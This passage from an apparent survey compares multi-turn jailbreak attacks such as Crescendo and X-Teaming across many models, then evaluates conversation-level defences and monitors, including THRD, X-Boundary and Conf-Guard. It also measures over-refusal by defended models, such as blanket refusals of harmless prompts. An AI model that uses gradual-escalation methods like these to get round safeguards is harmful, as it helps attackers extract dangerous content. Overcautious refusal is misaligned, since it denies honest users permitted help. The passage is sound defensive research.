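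Success rate and HarmScore sometimes moved in opposite directions. When the attack used five questions per request instead of three, the success rate on HarmBench rose from 56% to 69%, but the HarmScore fell from 0.78 to 0.73. Chan and colleagues suspect that the extra questions brought in irrelevant material.

To check HarmScore, 27 graduate students labelled 360 answers as harmful or not, with three labels for each answer. Overall, HarmScore's correlation with their labels was about the same as that of an ordinary GPT-4o judge (0.726 and 0.723). HarmScore did better on requests for instructions, such as those about chemicals, but worse on misinformation and cybercrime, where people often want a finished text and clear steps matter less.

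Neither measure shows whether an answer is correct. Chan and colleagues scored relevance instead, so a confidently written recipe with the wrong pepper could get nearly full marks. To test usefulness directly, researchers would give one group of cooks the assistant's answers and another group only ordinary cookbooks, then compare the sauces. They can't safely do this for most of the harms in these benchmarks, so having experts check each step of an answer is probably the best substitute.

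### The spread across 21 models

Zhang and colleagues also combined parts of existing attacks into a new one and tested it on 21 models. They allowed up to 20 messages per request, with no restarts, and judged success on the five-point scale. The new attack beat the attacks it came from on 19 of the 21 models, though on Gemini 3 Pro it won by only one request. The table shows results for eleven of the models.

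| Target model | Recombined attack | Crescendo | X-Teaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 8B | 99.4% | 87.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 89.9% | 64.8% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.6% | 81.8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 81.1% | 49.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.1% | 57.9% | 47.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.5% | 62.9% | 40.3% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 56.0% | 42.1% | 37.7% |
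| GPT-5 | 38.7% | 25.2% | 32.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24.5% | 30.8% | 3.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.2% | 21.4% | 0.6% |

Robustness varies widely between models, and newer models are not always more robust. GPT-5 was much more robust than GPT-4o, but Llama 4 Scout was less robust than the older Llama 3 8B. Zhang and colleagues point out that the results for closed models may partly reflect filters and monitoring around the model.

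A model can also look safe because the tester chose the wrong attack. X-Teaming's success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 3.1%, a tenth of Crescendo's. Nemotron 3 Super resisted nearly all of Lempinen and colleagues' adapted Red Queen conversations, but the recombined attack succeeded against it on more than half of the requests in MT-JailBench.

### Cisco's tests of open and closed models

Cisco has compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks in two reports. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

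| Target model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 12.7% | 86.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Phi-4 | 6.4% | 54.2% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 7.4% | 48.4% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.4% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 15.3% | 25.9% |

The average success rate was 13.1% for single-turn attacks and 64.2% for multi-turn attacks. Chang and colleagues describe the increase as twofold to tenfold, but their figures range from 1.7 to 8.5 times.

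This increase does not isolate the effect of using a conversation. Cisco drew the 1,024 single-turn prompts at random from its own collection, while the conversations pursued a separate list of 96 goals. Each single-turn prompt was tried once, whereas the multi-turn attacker could adapt its messages over an average of five to ten turns. The report lists 499 conversations "across all models", which would be only about 62 per model. GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Chang and colleagues warn that the scores may include errors in both directions.

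They attribute Gemma 3 1B's low multi-turn rate to Google's emphasis on safety. The model's size is at least as plausible an explanation. It is by far the smallest of the eight, and its single-turn rate was above average. It may have failed to follow the conversation or to write a competent answer, as some of the small models did in the Red Queen experiment.

Conley and Chang (2026) then tested 15 closed models in *Proprietary Problems*, using about 2,000 single prompts and 466 multi-turn attacks on each. The table shows eight of the models.

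| Target model | Single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (no reasoning) | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (reasoning) | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Single prompts succeeded more often than multi-turn attacks against all three Amazon Nova models, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest multi-turn success rate of the 15 models. Conley and Chang conclude that a model's single-turn result poorly predicts its resistance to multi-turn attacks. The choice of prompts may explain some of the cases where single prompts did better, because Cisco's staff deliberately included prompts that had worked before.

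Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn jailbreaks against Grok 4.1 Fast in an otherwise identical test. Customers using an application built on the model may have no way of knowing whether reasoning is on.

Cisco's rates count separate attacks, not goals, so they understate what an attacker could achieve by trying the same goal several times.

Four of the models also appear in MT-JailBench. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were far more resistant than Gemini 3 Pro in both tests. Cisco's attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning in 43.5% of cases and the recombined attack in 81.1%, so it looks safer than Gemini 3 Pro in one test and more vulnerable in the other. Large differences between models seem to carry over between tests better than exact percentages do.

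### What Anthropic reports about its newer models

Developers also run multi-turn tests and describe them in the system cards they publish about new models. In the card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic describes the model's overall performance on harmful requests as comparable to Sonnet 4.6's. However, Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about the final goal of a request earlier in a conversation. This is important against gradual attacks, because a model that objects at turn two gives the attacker less to build on.

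Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 behaved much like Opus 4.8 in multi-turn tests. In September 2026, the company reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations.

These comparisons show whether a model has improved on its predecessor, but they don't measure how often a determined attacker would succeed. Anthropic also updates its multi-turn tests to keep them relevant as new threats appear, so scores in different cards are comparable only if the company reruns the older models on the new test.

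Both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better with the system prompt that Anthropic uses on its chat website, claude.ai. Cisco tested the closed models in its study without such prompts or extra filters, so a finished product could be safer than the model Cisco tested. A system prompt can also help the attacker, as TombRaider's may have done.

Both independent comparisons date from May 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover the newest models. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products that share one underlying model but have different safeguards. Anyone who tests them will have to state which one they used, because the safeguards could change the success rate a great deal.

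### What a sound test should report

A statement of the attacker's budget should include turns, retries, fresh starts and total messages. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend setting the number of attempts before a test begins, so that researchers can't continue until they get a striking result. Ideally, researchers would publish the success rate after each attempt, so that readers could find the figure for the kind of attacker that concerns them.

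Researchers should publish the judge's exact instructions, the score required for a success, and the judge's error rate on answers from the attack under test. An error rate from another attack is a poor substitute, because judges that otherwise gave similar results disagreed on the foot-in-the-door answers. Researchers should also publish the full system prompt, preferably with a second set of results without it.

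The baseline should be direct requests for the same goals, scored by the same judge and given the same number of attempts. MT-JailBench has no such baseline, and Cisco's single-turn prompts covered different requests.

People who know the subject well enough to spot a wrong step should score usefulness separately. For an attack that starts with history, they should score only what the final answers add to the historical account.

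## Defences that train on or read whole conversations

A developer can defend a model against multi-turn attacks by training it on conversations, or by adding a separate check that reads the conversation and can stop it. Either way, the defence has to distinguish an attack from an honest conversation about the same subject. A low attack success rate isn't enough to show that it can, because a model that refuses everything would have a rate of zero. Past-tense fine-tuning, for example, stopped the attack but raised over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for Red Queen Guard.

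### Training on attack conversations

Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *X-Teaming*, used their own attack to produce safety data. They started from 10,000 harmful goals in 13 categories and generated 30,000 conversations averaging about five turns. Where the attack had succeeded, they replaced the harmful answers with refusals. The resulting dataset, XGuard-Train, contains examples of refusals after several cooperative turns, which single-request training data can't provide.

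They fine-tuned two small models on 14,000 of these conversations mixed with ordinary instructions. For comparison, they trained other copies on either the ordinary instructions alone or those instructions plus SafeMTData, an older set of 1,680 safety dialogues from the ActorAttack developers (ActorAttack is an earlier name for ActorBreaker). The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Safety data added | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success | School maths (GSM8K) |
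|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% |
| SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% |
| XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% |

Each dataset protected best against the attack used to build it. SafeMTData made almost no difference to X-Teaming's success rate, and XGuard-Train made little difference to ActorAttack's. XGuard-Train transferred better on Llama 3.1 8B, where it cut ActorAttack's success rate from 44.0% to 18.9%. Training on either dataset lowered Qwen's maths score, and SafeMTData cut it by more than half.

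The X-Teaming result for Llama is unclear. The paper's text gives an attack success rate of 22.6% after training on XGuard-Train, but its table gives 52.2%. The 52.2% comes from a stronger attack with up to 50 plans per request. The 80.5% for the model trained without safety data apparently does not, so these two figures are not comparable.

The paper tests over-refusal only on single prompts, using XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that merely sound dangerous. With XGuard-Train, the error rate fell from 34.9% to 27.8% on Qwen and rose from 24.0% to 28.0% on Llama.

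### X-Boundary and the cost in refusals

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured over-refusal much more thoroughly. They applied several existing training methods to the same multi-turn data, based on SafeMTData, and tested each method with three attacks and four sets of harmless prompts. In the table for Llama 3 8B, the over-refusal column is the plain average across those four sets.

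| Training method | ActorAttack | Red Queen | Crescendo | Over-refusal | Coding (HumanEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 25.0% | 34.0% | 9.4% | 59.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 37.2% | 54.3% |
| Preference training | 17.5% | 5.0% | 14.0% | 26.7% | 58.5% |
| Circuit breakers | 16.5% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 34.8% | 59.8% |
| X-Boundary | 16.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% | 14.8% | 59.8% |

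All four methods made the attacks much less successful. But the three older ones also made the model refuse roughly three to four times as many harmless prompts as before, while X-Boundary kept most of the protection with a much smaller increase in these refusals.

X-Boundary extends circuit breakers, which turn a model's internal representations of harmful answers away from their original direction. Lu and colleagues found that some harmless questions, such as one about what a drug does to the body, have representations close to the harmful ones. Training that disrupts the harmful representations then disrupts these too. X-Boundary therefore adds 500 such borderline questions with helpful answers, and a further loss:

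L_separate = max(0, cos(R_refusal, R_borderline))

Here R_refusal is the new model's representation of a refusal, and R_borderline is the original model's representation of a borderline question with its helpful answer. Training turns R_refusal away from R_borderline until the two are at right angles. With this training, the restaurant's assistant should keep the recipe secret but still tell a customer with an allergy that the sauce contains anchovies.

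Circuit breakers did little against Crescendo in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study, perhaps largely because of the training data rather than the method itself. In a further test on Qwen2.5 7B, training circuit breakers on single requests only cut Crescendo's success rate from 62% to 30% and ActorAttack's from 76.0% to 63.0%. Adding multi-turn examples lowered the rates to 12% and 15.5%.

The same multi-turn examples raised over-refusal on PHTest, one of the four test sets, from 14.7% to 43.7%. With the borderline questions and the new loss, over-refusal fell back to 15.0%, and ActorAttack's success rate rose only slightly, to 17.5%. X-Boundary also worked on the larger Qwen2.5 14B, but less well on two small reasoning models, where ActorAttack still succeeded in 34.0% of cases on one and 43.5% on the other.

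The ActorAttack results make the defence look stronger than it is, because the training data came from the same attack. Red Queen and Crescendo are better tests of generalisation, though the Crescendo figures are all multiples of 2%, so that test probably used only 50 requests. OR-Bench, one of the four over-refusal sets, comes from the same source as the borderline questions used in training. All four sets consist of single prompts, so they don't measure how often the trained model would break off a long, honest conversation.

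### Steering a conversation away from an unsafe region

Hu, Robey and Liu (2026), in *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness Against Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Attacks*, borrow a method from control engineering. Engineers describe a machine by its state, such as its position and speed, and calculate how each new input changes that state. In a conversation, the state x_t is a list of numbers that summarises the dialogue so far, and the input is the user's next message q_t:

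x_t = f(x_(t−1), q_t)

The researchers train one network to predict these changes and another, called a neural barrier function, to mark where the unsafe region begins. The filter blocks any message that would take the conversation into that region. The restaurant's filter could block a harmless question about a substitute pepper because of where the conversation was heading.

This defence trains a filter and leaves the target model unchanged. According to *TRACE*, the released version was trained on data from four multi-turn attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, including Crescendo and ActorAttack. Hu and colleagues report that it balances safety, helpfulness and over-refusal better than existing safeguards. But conversations with such an old model may not reflect how newer ones respond, and X-Teaming's success against models trained on SafeMTData shows that protection can transfer badly to a new attack.

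### One message, one session or several

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a safety monitor can observe an attack. A turn-level monitor reads only the current message or answer, a session-level monitor reads the whole conversation, and a cross-session monitor links several conversations and analyses them together.

A session-level monitor could catch the customer who gets the sauce recipe in a single chat, while a turn-level monitor would probably miss them. If several conversations each contain one part of the recipe, only a cross-session monitor can find the whole recipe.

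A session-level monitor can update its estimate of the risk after every turn and step in before the conversation ends, once there is enough evidence. Li and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how early a monitor intervenes as well as how many attacks it eventually detects. They had no suitable software for controlled experiments on attacks that use several sessions, and call for standard datasets of such attacks. The detectors described below all work within one session.

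### THRD: the direction of the conversation and the model's own answers

Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*, built a session-level check that requires no extra training. At each turn, a language model rates the risk of the latest message from 1 to 5. It also judges whether the conversation shows a harmful aim and, in riskier or later turns, whether the target's last answer could help someone cause harm. A formula combines the results:

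F = R + (1 − (R − 1) ÷ 4) × H

R is the rating of the latest message. H combines the two warnings from the preceding turn and is zero if there were none. The history counts fully when the latest message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it is clearly dangerous (R = 5). The score also rises slightly if the risk has not fallen over three turns. The target answers normally at scores up to 2, answers with safety restrictions between 2 and 3.5, and refuses above 3.5.

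Suppose R is 1 for a question about peppers. If the assistant has already revealed most of the recipe and H is 3, the total is 4 and the assistant refuses. If another customer opens a chat with the same question, H is 0, the total is 1 and the assistant answers.

Ma and colleagues compared THRD with SAGE and PROACT, two single-request defences that they applied separately at each turn. The table gives X-Teaming's success rate on HarmBench requests and the over-refusal rate on XSTest.

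| Target model | Defence | X-Teaming success | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 100% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | SAGE | 86.2% | 61.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | PROACT | 63.5% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | THRD | 4.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 86.7% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | SAGE | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | PROACT | 47.4% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | THRD | 1.6% | 18.8% |

THRD lowered general knowledge and maths scores by at most 1.5 percentage points. On Llama 3 8B, removing the analysis of the conversation raised X-Teaming's success rate from 1.6% to 26.1%, and removing the check on the target's answers raised it to 17.1%. THRD detected 18% of the attacks on Qwen and 29% of those on Llama at the first message, and most of the others at the second. The history and the answers evidently contained information that the latest message did not.

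The order of the history seems to have mattered less. When the researchers shuffled the earlier turns before the analysis, the success rate of another attack, Tempest, rose from 0.7% to 1.3% on Qwen and from 0.8% to 1.2% on Llama. They take this as evidence that THRD uses the order, but such small changes suggest most of the useful information was in the content of the turns.

THRD checks an answer only after the user has received it, so the result can affect only the next turn. If the assistant names the missing pepper in its last answer, the check comes too late. The analysis also adds about 15 seconds per turn on Qwen and 22 on Llama with a single graphics card.

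Once THRD has refused one message, it refuses everything else in that conversation. Removing this rule raised X-Teaming's success rate on Llama to 5.2%. But the rule also means that one mistaken refusal ends a harmless conversation, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too strict for general use. XSTest can't measure this harm because its prompts have no earlier turns to misread or later ones to refuse. The real rate of wrongly refused messages in long conversations could be well above 12.4% or 18.8%.

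### A small detector for long dialogues

A detector that uses a full language model at every turn is slow partly because the model relates each token to every other one. A conversation of 24 messages with 256 tokens each has 6,144 tokens, or about 38 million pairs in each layer of the network. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that reduces this work by first summarising each message separately as a list of numbers. A second network then compares the summaries and can look back at individual words.

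Researchers at the security company Zscaler trained the detector on 98,626 conversations, about half of them attacks. They tested it on another 14,038, of which 42% were attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Zscaler's detector | 92.1% | 2.8% |
| Average of the message summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 66.1% | 4.3% |
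| Llama 3.3 70B, last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |

The second row uses the same summaries but averages them, and its lower score suggests that the relations between messages are informative. Zscaler's detector had an advantage in the comparison with Claude because it had trained on similar attacks and on harmless chats from the same public collections. The researchers removed duplicates from the test set, but the remaining conversations were still of the same kind as the training data.

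The largest group of attacks in the training data, 24,392 conversations, consists of harmful requests in a respectable setting, such as an academic or historical one. A detector needs these examples, but it could also learn from them to treat an interest in history as a warning sign. The researchers tried to prevent this by including harmless conversations structured like attacks. But the 2.8% rate is an average over many kinds of harmless chat, and it could be much higher for honest conversations about historical crimes.

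### Conf-Guard: a guarantee, and what it assumes

Someone has to choose the score at which a detector stops a conversation. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) sets this threshold so that the detector stops a chosen share of attacks in time. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that doesn't require a theory of how the attacks work.

Suppose the restaurant's owner wants to stop 95% of attempts to get the recipe and has 99 conversations in which testers succeeded. A detector gives each conversation a safety score after every answer, and lower scores mean more danger. For each conversation, the owner notes the lowest score up to and including the first answer that leaked the recipe. A threshold at or above that score would have stopped the leak. She sorts these 99 scores from lowest to highest and uses the 95th as her threshold.

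If a new attack comes from the same source as the other 99, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the order. In 95 of those places it is no higher than the threshold, so the detector has at least a 95% chance of stopping the attack in time. In general, with n attack conversations and a target share γ, the owner uses the number in position

k = (n + 1) × γ, rounded up.

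The detector reads each answer before the user does, so the user never receives the answer that triggers it.

The guarantee requires the new attack and the old ones to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. Turns within a conversation can still depend on each other, and an attacker can adapt to the model's replies. The owner must also choose the scoring method without using the 99 conversations.

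Exchangeability fails when attackers develop new methods. To test this, Zhang and colleagues set the threshold on some attack strategies and evaluated it on others. The detector reached its target in most cases but not all. The guarantee is also an average over the mix of attacks, so a detector could catch nearly all the common ones, miss most of a rare kind, and still reach 95%.

The guarantee does not limit false alarms either. A detector that stops every conversation satisfies it, and with too few examples this is the only option. With 15 attack conversations and a 95% target, k is 16, but there are only 15 numbers, so the detector has to stop every conversation.

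The method's usefulness depends on the score. Zhang and colleagues combined existing safety classifiers with a measure of how much an answer differs from ordinary ones. To compare scores, they set each threshold to stop 5% of harmless conversations and counted the attacks that still succeeded. The table compares their best version with the safety filter Llama Guard 3.

| Source of the attacks | Conf-Guard | Llama Guard 3, no history | Llama Guard 3, with history |
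|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.8% | 22.1% | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.1% | 22.6% | 60.6% |
| Scale AI's human testers | 19.8% | 40.7% | 37.2% |

Conf-Guard missed about five times as many of the human attacks as of those written by GPT-4.1. The human test was also harder because its harmless conversations came from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ordinary users. Giving Llama Guard the conversation history made it much worse on the machine-written attacks and only slightly better on the human ones, so seeing earlier turns helps only if the detector can use them.

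Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that decides before the target answers, which avoids generating an answer the user will never see. This version failed to stop 61.6% of the human attacks by their first malicious message. Stopping an attack by that point is a stricter requirement than stopping the first harmful answer, but the result fits THRD's finding that the model's answers contain much of the evidence. *One Turn Too Late* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a defence that takes the responses into account.

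### Gradient-based detection in real conversations

*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tests how well GradSafe, a detector for single prompts, works in dialogue. GradSafe adds the start of a compliant answer ("Sure") to a prompt and calculates the gradient, which shows how each of the model's parameters would have to change to make that answer more likely. Harmful prompts tend to produce similar gradients in certain parameters, so GradSafe scores a prompt by how closely its gradient matches the average for known harmful prompts.

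The researchers applied GradSafe to groups of consecutive user messages and used the highest group score as the conversation's score. They measured detection with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

With Llama 3.1 8B as the model and three messages at a time, the detector had an AUC of 0.98 at separating the Scale AI testers' 537 attack conversations from 183 polished, harmless chats written by Gemini. The AUC fell to 0.76 when 2,000 real WildChat conversations replaced Gemini's chats. A threshold that wrongly flagged 8.7% of Gemini's chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

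Scoring one message at a time gave an AUC of 0.81 on the real chats, compared with 0.74 for scoring all the messages together. Sheta and colleagues suggest that harmless text dilutes the signal from the few messages that matter. But dilution can't be the whole explanation, because scoring all the messages together worked best on Qwen2.5 7B, although the results there were close to chance.

GradSafe failed to distinguish 149 successful Crescendo attacks from ordinary chats. Its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, when it read one message at a time. With three messages the AUC fell to about 0.31, meaning that it usually scored the attacks as safer than ordinary chats. GradSafe reads only the user's messages, which in Crescendo are mild and formal, while most of the harmful content is in the model's answers. Real users' messages about upsetting, political or technical subjects can resemble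 an attack.

### Classifiers in deployed products

AI companies also run classifiers around the models they sell, such as the input filter that missed most past-tense requests to OpenAI's o1 models. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, published in 2025, checked the user's input and the model's output separately. In January 2026, its researchers described a second generation with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it. The answer "two spoonfuls of ancho" reveals very little on its own, but it is clearly part of the recipe when read with the questions.

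Running a large classifier on every exchange takes a lot of computing power, so Anthropic's system screens all traffic with a lighter check and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. The researchers reported that this used about a fortieth of the computing power of the exchange classifier alone, and that the system refused 0.05% of real traffic. Anthropic built it for a narrow range of severe dangers, such as chemical and biological weapons, and it would be much harder to keep false alarms so low with a filter for every kind of harm.

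### Why most alarms are false

A false-alarm rate can apply to each turn or to each conversation, and the difference is large. Suppose a detector has a 1% chance of wrongly stopping an honest user at each turn. If the turns are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

1 − (1 − 0.01)^20 ≈ 18%.

In practice the turns are not independent. The detector may trigger repeatedly in a conversation about the history of poisoning and never in one about gardening. The share of conversations stopped could then be below 18%, but the errors would fall mostly on the same few people.

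The rarity of attacks causes another problem. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest conversations. A million conversations include 100 attacks, of which the detector catches 90. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 honest ones. The share of alarms that are correct is

90 ÷ (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

The same calculation applies to Zscaler's results. On a test set with 42% attacks, 95.9% of the detector's alarms were correct. If only one conversation in 10,000 were an attack, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 0.3% of alarms would be correct. At the same attack frequency, with 90% of attacks caught and a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, about 15% of alarms would be correct.

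A second check can help considerably. If it had the same error rates as the detector in the example and its errors were independent, it would flag 81 of the 90 real attacks and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms, so about 45% of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two classifiers with similar training data will often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

### Privacy, delay and honest users

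A session-level check reads text the model already has to read, so the company doesn't have to collect anything new. Sending flagged conversations to human reviewers intrudes more on privacy. In the example with one detector, reviewers would read about 111 honest conversations, many of them on sensitive subjects, for every real attack. Cross-session checks intrude further because the company has to store conversations and work out which ones belong together. This could expose a patient's medical history or a journalist's source, and there is still little evidence of how many attacks cross-session checks would stop.

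Checking answers before the user sees them also causes delay. Chat applications usually display an answer as the model writes it, but a detector like Conf-Guard has to wait for the complete answer. A company could check only the user's messages instead, but Conf-Guard and GradSafe both did badly on realistic tests of that approach.

False alarms are most likely to affect people whose work resembles the attack. A historian of bank robbery may well ask whether an old method would still work, a novelist may want a crime to be believable, and a fraud investigator needs to know how an old scheme has changed. All three could have good reasons to move from the past to the present.

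A less drastic response would reduce the harm from these mistakes. THRD's middle level, for example, lets the target answer with restrictions. The restaurant's assistant could keep talking about the founder's life and her mornings at the stove, and decline only to give the new pepper and the amounts. That would withhold what someone needs to cook the sauce while taking very little away from a historian.

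Researchers could ask historians, writers and investigators to hold long conversations about their real work, and count how often a defence interrupts them. XGuard-Train, X-Boundary and THRD all test over-refusal with single prompts. WildChat is more realistic, but most of its users are not doing this kind of work.
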